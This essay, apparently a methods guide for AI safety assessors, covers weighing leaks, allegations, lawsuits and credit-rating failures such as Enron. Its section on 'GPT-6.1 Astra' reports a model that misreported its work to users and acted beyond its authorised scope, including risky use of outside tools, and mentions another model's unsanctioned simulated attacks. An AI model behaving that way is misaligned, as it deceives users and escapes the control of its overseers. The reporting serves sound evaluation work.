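Critics of the fees often point to Egan-Jones, a small agency that investors paid by subscription. According to CFO, it cut Enron to junk in late October, a month before its larger rivals, and rated the telecoms company WorldCom as junk for almost a year before WorldCom's bankruptcy. It had no inside information. But Egan-Jones had started 2001 with a higher rating for Enron than S&P or Moody's had, and it briefly raised its rating when Enron and Dynegy announced their merger. Two good calls are weak evidence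 for a business model, especially as a small agency can change a rating without forcing anybody to sell.

The law professor Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, blames regulation more than fees. Many laws require investors to use ratings, so a rating works as a licence to reach the market. Borrowers will pay for that licence whether or not the rating is useful, so agencies have little commercial reason to look harder. An AI safety assessor could face the same problem if governments require an audit but say little about its quality.

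The case against fees is stronger for mortgage securities, bonds that banks assemble from thousands of home loans. A few banks put together most of the deals, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its next deal to another. On July 10, 2007, Moody's downgraded 399 subprime mortgage securities issued the year before, and S&P warned that it might downgrade 612. New Century, one of the largest lenders to risky borrowers, had filed for bankruptcy three months earlier. On January 30, 2008, S&P downgraded or put on review more than 8,000 ratings of subprime mortgage securities and investments built from them. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated Aaa in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

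The original ratings were a larger mistake than the lateness of these downgrades. Partnoy had warned before the crisis that the agencies' models did not properly account for the chance that many of the underlying assets would fail together. Better procedures for handling rumours and lawsuits would not have fixed the models.

A more recent dispute concerns private credit, the loans that investment funds and other non-bank lenders make directly to companies. US insurers hold many of these loans, and a higher rating lets them set aside less capital against losses. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together US state regulators, looked at 109 investments that switched in 2023 from its own office's rating to a confidential agency rating. The new rating was higher for 80% of them and lower for 4%. The NAIC also found that small agencies' ratings averaged three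 steps above its office's, and large agencies' ratings averaged 1.9 steps above.

In May 2025 the NAIC took the study down for "further editorial work". Fitch then used it in a report criticising smaller rivals. One of them, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), called the study statistically unsound and accused Fitch of misleading the market. Fitch stood by its report and said that earlier NAIC studies had reached similar conclusions. Scope Ratings (2026), a competing agency, included the Financial Times' coverage of the dispute in a submission to the EU's markets regulator.

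Neither side has clearly won this argument. Insurers are most likely to buy a new rating when they expect it to be higher, so the 80% figure may show only that they shop around, not that the new ratings are wrong. Later defaults would be better evidence. According to the same coverage, KBRA gave a triple-A rating to the top slice of securities from Tricolor, a subprime car lender, months before the lender went bankrupt in 2025 amid allegations of fraud. The bankruptcy alone is weak evidence that the rating was wrong, because investors in the top slice are paid first and may still recover their money. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reports newer research that also found ratings in this market too generous.

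This argument now also applies to AI companies as borrowers. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, which were advising Anthropic and OpenAI on selling shares to the public, were lobbying the agencies to rate both companies investment grade. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* compares the pressure on the agencies with the years before 2008, but points out that the risks are easy to see this time, so the agencies could not claim they were unaware of them.

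### Hindsight and deception

The agencies first defended themselves by citing their record. Fewer than 1% of bonds with the top rating default over ten years, and the committee's staff accepted that ratings are generally right. Everyone who studied Enron in 2002 also already knew that it had gone bankrupt. Many companies survive a bad press story, an official inquiry and a resignation, and few people remember that the agencies were right not to downgrade them.

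The staff pointed out in response that most companies are honest, so an agency can be right about most of them without looking much beyond their accounts. If one company in a hundred is hiding a fraud, an agency that believes every company will still be right about the other 99. A good overall record is therefore weak evidence that an agency can detect fraud. For the same reason, an AI assessor should be careful about citing a long record of uneventful assessments.

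The agencies also said, correctly, that Enron had deceived them. In 1999, S&P asked for full information about Enron's off-balance-sheet partnerships. Enron responded with presentations that it called a "kitchen sink" analysis, but they left out several partnerships, including Fastow's. Enron also disguised almost $4 billion of loans as financial hedges. "This was not a ratings problem," Barone told the Senate committee. "This was a fraud problem." He pointed out that S&P's analysts were not forensic accountants and could not issue subpoenas.

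This excuses part of the failure, because analysts could hardly have found loans that Enron had worked so hard to hide. But they could read the proxy statement without a subpoena, and they could notice that Enron wouldn't say how much its trading business earned. Diaz accepted that Moody's could have investigated the footnote about the partnerships further. Barone's defence also gets weaker over time, because by late October the agencies had good reason to stop trusting what Enron told them.

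### Downgrades that cause a collapse

A downgrade can bring about the default it predicts. This usually happens through a rating trigger, a clause in a loan or other contract that lets creditors demand early payment or more security if the borrower's rating falls. S&P's cut to BBB− on November 9 set off one such clause, which led to the $690 million demand. Enron also had about $3.3 billion of obligations in two trusts, Osprey and Marlin, which would fall due if its share price dropped below a set level and any of the three agencies cut it to junk. The share price had already met the Osprey condition months before the bankruptcy, so only a cut to junk was still needed for that trust's obligations to fall due.

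Suppose a company has a 5% chance of default if it keeps its investment grade and a 50% chance if it loses that grade. Because the agency's decision partly determines whether the company defaults, either rating would be roughly accurate once chosen, and the agency cannot find the right one just by studying the company harder.

Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank that served technology companies, is a more recent example. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and it disclosed the losses in its accounts. In early March 2023 Moody's still rated the bank's parent company A3, four steps above junk. Moody's then told the bank privately that it was considering a downgrade, and the bank tried to limit the damage by selling bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and raising new capital. It announced these measures on March 8, and Moody's cut the rating one step, to Baa1,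 the same day. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on March 9, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

Moody's acted late, given that the losses were public. Its warning helped start the events that led to the run. An earlier downgrade might have done less harm, because the bank would have had more time to raise money before its customers panicked.

The main problem with delaying a downgrade because it might be self-fulfilling is that the delay protects the company and its existing lenders at the expense of anyone who buys its bonds in the meantime, and the losses are larger if the company fails anyway. Diaz said that Moody's had known about Enron's rating triggers and would not have let them stop a downgrade to junk. If so, the fear of a self-fulfilling downgrade explains little of Moody's delay. A better remedy is to make the triggers public. In January 2002, S&P promised to push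 for this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S&P Says It Will Change Its Credit-Rating Process*.

AI safety assessors should worry less than credit agencies do that a downgrade will make the problem worse, because a low rating doesn't usually make a model more dangerous. This could change if insurers and large customers start writing safety ratings into their contracts. A developer that lost several insurers or customers at once might cut its spending on safety, so an assessor would want to know about those clauses before acting.

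### The complaint that agencies had become too quick

Within months of the Enron hearings, investors were complaining that the agencies now downgraded companies at the slightest hint of trouble, according to an August 2002 New York Times report carried by Investment Executive. S&P had just cut the French media company Vivendi to junk after it announced a $12 billion half-year loss, and Vivendi's shares fell by another 25% that day. Glenn Reynolds, who ran the research firm CreditSights, had told the Senate committee in March how ineffective the agencies had been at getting information out of Enron. By August he was warning that fast downgrades could create a "nightmare scenario" by raising companies' borrowing costs just as they needed new loans.

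The complaints continued into 2003. On February 11 Moody's cut the debt of El Paso, an energy company, by five steps, and the company's shares hit a record low by the next day, according to IR Impact's *Rating credit ratings*. Christopher Mahoney of Moody's had already answered the critics in the August report. He said that most of the downgrades were in two troubled industries, telecoms and energy trading, and that Moody's had to be honest about its opinions even when they were disruptive. He admitted that Moody's had sometimes downgraded a company as little as two months after rating it, and said the agency didn't like doing so.

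Some of these downgrades may have been overreactions by agencies that had just been publicly humiliated. But a five-step cut is weak evidence that an agency moves too fast, because unless the company's finances changed overnight, at least some of those steps were overdue. Enron's last cuts were also abrupt (five steps from Moody's, six from S&P and more than eight from Fitch) because the agencies had waited so long.

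## Weighing allegations and leaks

An assessor has to estimate how likely an allegation is to be true before comparing it with an action threshold. The estimate will be rough, but a fixed procedure for handling new allegations makes it depend less on who is accusing whom and how forcefully.

### Handling a new allegation

The assessor should write down the exact words of the former employee who says that a developer hid failed safety tests, then split them into claims that could be true or false separately. This accusation contains at least four: that the tests took place, that the model failed them, that the published report omitted them, and that somebody omitted them to mislead. One internal document might establish the first three but not the motive. Splitting the accusation also guards against overconfidence, because the whole can't be more probable than its least probable part.

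Small differences in wording also matter. Korbak says he was told that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. That could be an accurate account of the conversation even if OpenAI's real reason was different.

The assessor then asks whether each claim is specific enough to check. The claim "The model failed two biosecurity tests in March, and the report published in April lists neither" is specific enough, because it refers to records the assessor can look for. A vague claim may still be true, so it is worth asking the source for details before setting it aside.

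Assessors should next establish how the source knows. An engineer who ran the tests has better evidence than one who heard about them from a colleague. People also mix what they saw with what they concluded, often without noticing. The engineer may have seen the results disappear from a draft and only inferred that a manager wanted to deceive customers.

If there are documents, the assessor should ask for the original files instead of screenshots, find out who has handled them, and compare names, dates and formatting with documents it knows to be genuine. Many emails carry a cryptographic signature that the sender's mail server adds automatically. If the signature checks out, the message passed through the sender's mail system and nobody has since changed the signed parts. A screenshot of a chat message has no such signature, and anyone can fake one in minutes.

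Corroboration has to come from somewhere other than the original source, so the assessor should trace each account back to whoever first observed the event and count the observers.

The assessor should then put the claim to the developer, with a specific question and a reasonable deadline. General denials are weak evidence because guilty and innocent companies both issue them, but a detailed reply can settle the matter. If the developer shows that the two "failed tests" came from broken testing software, and that the model passed when engineers repeated them, the assessor avoids a serious mistake.

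Asking a developer about a leak can expose the source, so the assessor must plan how to protect that person before contacting anyone. In 2017 a reporter for The Intercept, a news site, showed US officials a copy of a leaked intelligence report to check that it was genuine. Investigators noticed creases suggesting that someone had printed it, then found that six people had done so and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer. She was later imprisoned for the leak. An AI assessor should never send a developer the leaked file. It can instead ask for every test result from a period of several months, which would include the disputed ones without singling them out. It should also warn sources that whistleblower laws such as California's SB 53 may not cover them when they talk to a private assessor.

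### The research-misconduct rule

American universities have followed a similar sequence since 1989, when the federal government first regulated how they handle accusations of scientific fraud. The current rule covers research funded by the US Public Health Service and defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

A university must open an inquiry if an allegation fits that definition, concerns research the rule covers, and is "sufficiently credible and specific" for someone to identify potential evidence. Nobody has to show that the allegation is probably true. The inquiry is a preliminary look at the evidence. It leads to a full investigation if there is a reasonable basis for thinking that the allegation concerns misconduct and the early fact-finding suggests that it may have substance. To make a finding of misconduct, the university must show by a preponderance of the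 evidence that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly rather than through honest error.

The standard of proof rises as the consequences get worse, as it does in the threshold formula. The rule also addresses tampering with evidence and damage to reputations, which a formula can't. A university must secure the relevant records no later than the day it notifies the accused researcher, so that nobody can alter them. If it finds no misconduct, it must make reasonable efforts to restore the researcher's reputation. An outside assessor can't seize a developer's servers, but it can save copies of public pages before contacting the developer and ask the developer in writing to preserve the test logs.

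The rule's main weakness is that universities investigate their own staff. In 2008 Bradford Perez, a medical student in Anil Potti's laboratory at Duke University, wrote a detailed account of faulty methods in Potti's cancer research. Duke did not open a misconduct inquiry at the time, and clinical trials that relied on the research enrolled patients into 2010. The federal Office of Research Integrity found misconduct in 2015. Perez's account easily met the rule's standard for an inquiry, so a low threshold is of little use if the organisation applying it does not want to find misconduct. An outside assessor that is not paid by the developer has less to lose from opening an inquiry.

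### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services judge a source and its information separately. NATO's version, often called the Admiralty system, gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Source | Information |
| --- | --- |
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
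| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability unknown | 6: truth unknown |

Grading the source separately from the information is sensible, because a source's honesty doesn't settle whether a particular claim is true. A safety researcher with a long record of accuracy who repeats office gossip might be rated B4. An anonymous account with no history that sends a file the assessor can match to public records might be rated F2.

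In practice, analysts find it hard to grade the source and the information separately, and the second grade adds very little when it follows the first. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied reports from US Army field exercises in 1968 and found that the two grades tended to match. Analysts who gave a source a B, for example, usually gave the information a 2.

Analysts also disagree about what the grades mean. In 2023 David Mandel and colleagues published two small experiments in which 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts saw combinations of grades and estimated how likely the information was to be accurate. When the two grades conflicted, analysts agreed with each other less and were less consistent with their own earlier answers, even though separate grading is meant for such cases. Daniel Irwin and Mandel argued in 2019 that such scales mask subjective judgement instead of guiding it.

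The scale also has analysts judge information partly by whether it fits what they already believe, so a true report that surprises everyone gets a low grade. This would be a serious fault in AI assessment, where the most important leak may well contradict everything the developer has published.

British police now grade information by how the source came by it. Their scale distinguishes information the source knows directly, information the source knows indirectly but someone has corroborated, and information that is indirect and uncorroborated. These are questions of fact, so two assessors are more likely to agree on whether an engineer ran the tests than on whether the engineer's story is "possibly true". An AI safety assessor would probably do best to describe the source's track record, access and any corroboration in plain words, and then give a range of probabilities instead of a code.

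### Combining evidence with odds

To get from those notes to a probability, it helps to work in odds. Odds of 1:9 mean one chance that the claim is true for every nine that it is false, which is a probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Each new piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

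Suppose an assessor thinks about one developer in ten would leave failed tests out of a safety report. An insider then says that a particular developer did. Next, the assessor obtains and authenticates an internal document listing the missing tests. Finally, a second newspaper runs the story, quoting the same insider.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
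| Starting point | none | 1:9 | 10% |
| Insider's account | 4 | 4:9 | 31% |
| Authenticated document | 6 | 24:9 | 73% |
| Second newspaper, wrongly counted as a new witness | 4 | 96:9 | 91% |

The last row is a mistake because the second newspaper would have printed much the same story whether the insider was right or wrong, so the story's likelihood ratio is close to 1. The ratio might be 1.1 if the paper's editors questioned the insider themselves, which would raise the probability from 73% to about 75%. Under the thresholds in the earlier worked example, 73% justifies a downgrade but not a public finding of deception, which needs 80%. Counting the same insider twice would push the probability past 80% and lead the assessor to publish that finding.

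US intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. A presidential commission later found that the Pentagon's human intelligence service had circulated almost 100 reports from him. The file would have seemed to contain a lot of evidence, but nearly all of it came from one man whom American officials had hardly met. He admitted in 2011 that he had made up his story.

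The ratio for the document also assumes that the assessor has already allowed for the insider's account. If the insider supplied the document, the two aren't independent, and the assessor should ask how likely someone with a false story would be to supply a genuine file that seems to support it.

### Where the ratios come from

A likelihood ratio compares two guesses. Someone who gives the insider's account a ratio of 4 might think that an insider would give such an account at 40% of developers that hid tests and at 10% of developers that didn't.

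Research on corporate fraud helps somewhat with the first guess. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found in 2010 that employees had exposed about 17% of them. If employees at 4% of honest companies made a similar accusation, the ratio would again be about 4. But the 17% comes only from frauds that somebody exposed, and the 4% is invented, because nobody seems to have counted false accusations at honest companies. There are no comparable figures for AI developers.

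The result should therefore be a range. If the insider's ratio could be from 2 to 8 and the document's from 3 to 12, the 73% becomes a range of 40% to 91%. If the starting probability could also be from 5% to 20%, the range widens to 24% to 96%. An assessor can justify a notice of review with this range, since even the low end is above 20%, but it shouldn't publish a finding of deception.

The arithmetic does at least show which disagreement matters. If two staff members both start at 10% but one ends at 40% and the other at 91%, they can see that they disagree about the insider and the document, and can investigate both further. Assessors could also improve their ratios by recording every allegation they receive and its outcome, which would give them their own figures after some years.

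### Self-interested sources, selective leaks and forgeries

Sources often have a motive to accuse a developer. A dismissed employee may be angry, and a rival's staff may want the developer to lose customers. A motive lowers the likelihood ratio of a person's word because it makes an accusation more likely even if the claim is false. It reduces the value of a document the assessor has authenticated much less, since the file is the same whoever sent it. Similarly, under the research-misconduct rule, a complaint is made in good faith if the accuser reasonably believes it on the information available, so even a jealous colleague can meet the standard.

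Ignoring sources who stand to gain from an allegation can be a serious mistake. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were among those who accused the German payments company Wirecard of fraud. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned short selling of Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists who had reported on the company. Wirecard collapsed the following year after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist.

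Former OpenAI staff present the same difficulty. Fortune (2025) reported on a declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company by Todor Markov, who had moved from OpenAI to its rival Anthropic. Markov said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge and involvement in company practices. Markov's employer competes with OpenAI, but he had also worked at OpenAI and may have heard what Altman told staff. An assessor should ask him for the occasion, the words and the reason he thinks them false. If the reason turned out to be documents already in the press, his declaration would add little to them. (Claims made in court raise some further issues.)

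The likelihood ratio of a selective leak depends on how many documents the leaker had to choose from. Suppose one internal email in 1,000 looks damning out of context, even at an honest company. Someone with access to 10,000 emails could expect to find about ten that do. At least one such email would almost certainly exist whether or not the allegation is true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The assessor should therefore ask how many documents the leaker had access to, and request the rest of the thread.

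Forgers can also hide a false passage among true ones. In 2017 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, showed that somebody had altered documents stolen from the journalist David Satter before publishing them alongside genuine ones. Authenticating most of the files in a leak therefore proves little about the rest, especially any that contain the accusation.

In 2004 CBS News broadcast memos that seemed to show George W. Bush getting favourable treatment in the Texas Air National Guard, without checking their provenance. It had only photocopies, which the experts it consulted could not authenticate. Its source later admitted lying about where he got them. CBS had to say that it could not vouch for the memos, and the argument over them largely displaced the question of Bush's service. An assessor that publishes one forged email about a developer should expect the argument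 over it to displace every true claim in its report.

Compilations can lead assessors to count the same evidence twice. "The OpenAI Files", for example, is a report by two nonprofit watchdogs that draws on legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts (Nolan, 2025). It is a convenient index to the allegations, but a scorecard compiler who cites both the Files and the articles behind them counts those articles twice.

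### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper reported on the news site Vox that OpenAI had been making departing employees sign agreements never to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the article. Piper had seen the agreement, which lasted for life and prohibited employees from even acknowledging that it existed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

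The central allegation took less than a week to establish. Altman wrote the next day that the exit documents had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation", and apologised. On May 22 Vox published some of the documents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company confirmed on May 23 that it was dropping the language and releasing most former employees from those clauses. The evidence now included the company's own admission as well as a reporter's description of a document, and companies seldom admit to something this embarrassing if it isn't true.

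Other claims in the same story had weaker support. Vox's documents were good evidence that OpenAI had threatened to take equity, but not that it had taken any. In one email, the company told an employee who asked for more time that not signing "could impact your equity". OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and nothing in the documents contradicted this.

The hardest claim to weigh concerned what Altman knew. He had written that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published incorporation documents, dated April 10, 2023, for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. The documents gave the company broad powers to take equity back. Business Insider noted that Altman had signed them and presented this as a reason to question his statement. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* went further, reporting that the documents "suggest Altman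 did know". Both outlets relied on Vox's leak, so their reports added no independent evidence.

Altman's signature shows that he approved the document, but not that he read every clause or knew how staff would use it against people who were leaving. Chief executives sign many papers that lawyers have drafted. For illustration, suppose an assessor started at even odds that Altman knew about the threats, and thought he would certainly have signed if he knew and had a 50% chance of signing if he didn't. The likelihood ratio would be 2, and the probability that he knew would rise from 50% to 67%. That is a good reason to ask him, as Vox did (OpenAI did not directly answer), but it is well short of the 80% required for a public finding that he lied.

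The agreements should also have changed how assessors interpreted former employees' earlier silence. If a former employee would speak up about a serious safety problem with 50% probability, hearing nothing from that employee halves the odds that the problem exists. If a threat to the employee's savings cuts that probability to 5%, the same silence lowers the odds by only a twentieth. Before May 2024, an assessor that took comfort from the lack of complaints by OpenAI's former staff was relying on silence that the company had pressured them to keep.

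Some people spoke anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, was prepared to give up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing. That willingness is strong evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes a New York Times report from that June, in which a group including Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI and of using the agreements to stop workers raising concerns. Members who had received one of the agreements were new witnesses to that practice, but the charge of recklessness was a judgement, and an assessor would need to ask what events it was based on.

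An assessor should ask every developer for its standard exit agreement and ask each source what they have signed. When OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements in 2024, Bloomberg reported an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

News reports can be a good model for recording what remains uncertain. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) cites the company as its source for the change in the contracts, and one unnamed person as its source for a staff meeting about them. An assessor that kept these attributions in its notes would know which claims to recheck if the unnamed person proved unreliable.

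### The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Within a day the story had spread widely, in versions that differed in important ways.

The original report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), was based on an on-the-record interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, rather than on anonymous accusations. According to the article, Jain said that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It showed "higher levels of deception", meaning it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

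Zeff's summary of the interview uses the word "deception" outside quotation marks. In a milder statement to the Washington Post, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on "how it communicates back to the user" about its work. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, attributed the claim of deception to Jain's statement, while Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, attributed the details to press reports. Jain may well have used the word "deception", but describing work badly is a different problem from misleading users, and an assessor should find out which one OpenAI's tests detected before repeating either claim.

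The outlets also disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. The Associated Press story in Japan Today, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described a delay, while IANS reported a cancellation. Both may be partly right. OpenAI dropped the product, but Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reported that the company would keep using the same base model to build later versions of GPT-6.

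| Claim | Basis | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned | OpenAI's confirmation | Confirmed |
| The model fell short on scope and on reporting its work to users | Jain's quoted words | Confirmed as OpenAI's judgement; the test results are not public |
| The model was more deceptive than its predecessor | Zeff's summary of an interview with Jain | Reported, and attributed to a named official |
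| The model sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe | Zeff's summary | Reported, with no published examples |
| The model took part in the unauthorised access to government websites | None | Unsupported |

The last row is there because several articles put the two stories side by side, and a hurried reader could easily have connected them. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had entered US and Australian government websites in ways it had not intended. IANS pointed out that nothing in the reports connected those incidents with GPT-6.1 Astra.

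The value of having several outlets report a story depends on the claim. Several newsrooms received a statement from Jain, so their reports are good evidence that OpenAI said these things. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed the Journal's story, so it adds little evidence even of that. None of the reports independently confirms that the model deceived users, because they all rely on OpenAI's account of its own tests.

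Companies seldom invent faults in their own products, which makes the account fairly credible. Jackson expected cynics to call the announcement an attempt to attract investors and public interest, but noted signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI also risked losing customers, some of whom were promising to switch to Anthropic. Publicity is therefore a possible motive, but not a very likely one. A developer that admits to two faults may still have found others that it didn't disclose.

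The UK's AI Security Institute reported the same day that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. This makes it somewhat more believable that its successor also overstepped its instructions, but an assessor would be wrong to list the finding as a test of the successor.

On this evidence an assessor could state publicly that OpenAI had withheld a model after it fell short in the company's own alignment tests, but not how badly the model had behaved. Downgrading OpenAI for the admission alone would be unwise, because a working release process is supposed to hold back faulty models, and other developers would learn to keep quiet. The assessor should ask OpenAI for the test results, GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same tests, and a list of where GPT-6.1 Astra is still running inside the company.

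## Weighing lawsuits and official investigations

A lawsuit starts with unchecked allegations, like a leak or a newspaper story. As the case proceeds, a court can make a developer hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath, which no private assessor can do. It therefore seems sensible to give more weight to the documents and sworn testimony a case produces than to the filing itself. This rule holds up fairly well, but most cases end before the public sees much evidence, and an assessor still has to decide how to weigh those cases.

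### What each stage of a civil case establishes

| Stage | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint | Somebody will make the accusation in public, and a lawyer thinks the law covers it | Whether any of it is true |
| Ruling on a motion to dismiss | Whether the alleged facts, if true, could break the law | Whether they are true |
| Discovery and unsealed exhibits | What the documents contain and what witnesses swore | The missing context, and whether the witnesses are right |
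| Preliminary injunction | A judge expects one side to win, or thinks it has a serious case, and sees harm in waiting | The final answer |
| Summary judgment | Nobody genuinely disputes the important facts, and the law favours one side | Facts that neither side had a reason to contest |
| Verdict | A jury or judge found the claim proved, usually as more likely than not | Anything outside the legal claim |
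| Appeal | Whether the lower court made a legal error | Usually, the facts |
| Settlement | Both sides preferred a deal to carrying on | Who was right |

The lawyer who signs a federal complaint certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation. The second option allows a lot of guesswork. Plaintiffs often plead facts "on information and belief", meaning they believe them but do not know them first-hand.

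In a motion to dismiss, the defendant argues that the case should end even if the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the judge assumes that they are. A judge who lets a claim about hidden safety tests proceed has therefore not yet examined the tests. A dismissal can be just as uninformative about what happened. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI lost because its complaint, even after one revision, did not plausibly allege that OpenAI had knowingly taken or used secrets from former xAI staff. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had done so.

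The evidence in a lawsuit comes from discovery, when each side must give the other relevant documents and lawyers question witnesses under oath in depositions. Most of this stays private. The public usually sees only what lawyers attach to later motions and the judge agrees to unseal, so unsealed exhibits resemble a selective leak. They are stronger evidence than most leaks because the other side can file the rest of an email thread, and because forging an exhibit or lying under oath is a crime.

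Questioning can also reveal where an accusation came from. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman of a pattern of lying, and that he had given it to board members before they briefly removed Altman in 2023. He also testified that most of the screenshots in it came from one colleague, Mira Murati. Someone who had only the memo might have counted it as dozens of separate pieces of evidence. Todor Markov's declaration in the same case was weaker testimony because it was a written statement that no opposing lawyer had yet questioned him about.

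A preliminary injunction orders somebody to do something, or stop doing it, until the court decides the case. Judges often grant one within weeks, on limited evidence, so assessors should treat it as an informed prediction of the outcome. Summary judgment is more useful to them because the judge usually sets out the undisputed facts and where in the record to find them.

A civil verdict can leave considerable doubt about whether a claim is true. Most civil juries need only find the claim more likely true than not, and they rarely give reasons. That standard is well below the 80% required for a public finding of deception in the earlier worked example. Appeal judges mostly look for legal mistakes. If they overturn a verdict because the jury heard the wrong instructions, that doesn't cast doubt on whether the emails the jury read are genuine.

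### When a regulator investigates

A regulator's investigation opens, sometimes leads to a charge, and eventually closes, and the public generally sees less of it than of a lawsuit. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can open an investigation because of a complaint or a news story. The opening shows that an official thought the matter worth asking about, so an assessor should ask about it too, but it adds little evidence beyond whatever prompted it.

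The FTC's commissioners need "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law before they bring a charge. By then the staff have usually read many of the company's documents, so a regulator's complaint normally deserves more weight than a private plaintiff's, though how much more depends on what the company handed over.

Agencies can close investigations because they found nothing, ran short of staff, lacked jurisdiction or got new leaders with other priorities. The FTC typically warns in its closing letters that the decision does not mean no violation occurred. Unless an agency publishes its reasons, a closed investigation should reassure an assessor only slightly.

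### How often cases end early

Securities class actions about AI are a useful comparison because the investors who bring them accuse companies of misleading the public about their technology. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, counted seven in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) looked at the nine rulings on motions to dismiss in cases filed between January 2023 and June 2025. In all nine, the judge dismissed at least part of the case.

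That figure is less decisive than it sounds, because nine is a small number and "at least part" covers cases that lost only a few claims as well as cases that ended. In the suits against General Motors and the online marketplace GigaCloud, investors could still pursue important claims.

Most of these cases are too recent to show how often they settle, so the wider category is a better guide. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks federal securities class actions, has found that about half of those filed from 1997 to the early 2020s settled, a little over 40% ended in dismissal, and fewer than 1% reached a trial verdict. An assessor that ignored a lawsuit until the verdict would therefore ignore nearly all of them for good. (Securities fraud has unusually strict pleading rules, so these rates may not fit a state's lawsuit or a family's claim over a death.)

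Assessors also can't learn much from the mere fact that a lawsuit was filed. Pao and colleagues describe how, when share prices fall, plaintiffs' lawyers look for gaps between what companies promised and what they delivered. The timing of such a suit may therefore depend as much on the share price as on the company's conduct.

### Why dismissal or settlement does not clear a developer

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) studies how companies and governments resist requests for evidence about automated systems. It describes a catch-22 in which plaintiffs must show why they need access to a system before the company has to give them information about it, but cannot show this without that information. An earlier draft by Cen and colleagues cites the law professor Alexander Reinert, who makes the same complaint about motions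 to dismiss. Plaintiffs must plead specific facts to get discovery, but those facts are often in the defendant's private records.

The clearest numbers concern TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to its source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In one California case, the court thought published descriptions and validation studies were enough without the code. A New Jersey court disagreed in 2021, pointing out that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies in question.

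The New Jersey defendant had an advantage that few plaintiffs have, because a court in an earlier case had ordered the release of the code for FST, a similar program. An audit found that FST left out certain weakly informative data, an omission that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The documentation didn't reveal this, so if the earlier court had refused, a judge relying on the documentation would have seen no problem with FST.

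These are mostly criminal and immigration cases, not disputes about chatbots or AI agents, and apart from the TrueAllele survey they are examples rather than a representative sample. But the central problem is probably worse in lawsuits against a leading AI developer, which may hold the only copies of the model, test results and logs, and may have replaced the model by the time anyone sues.

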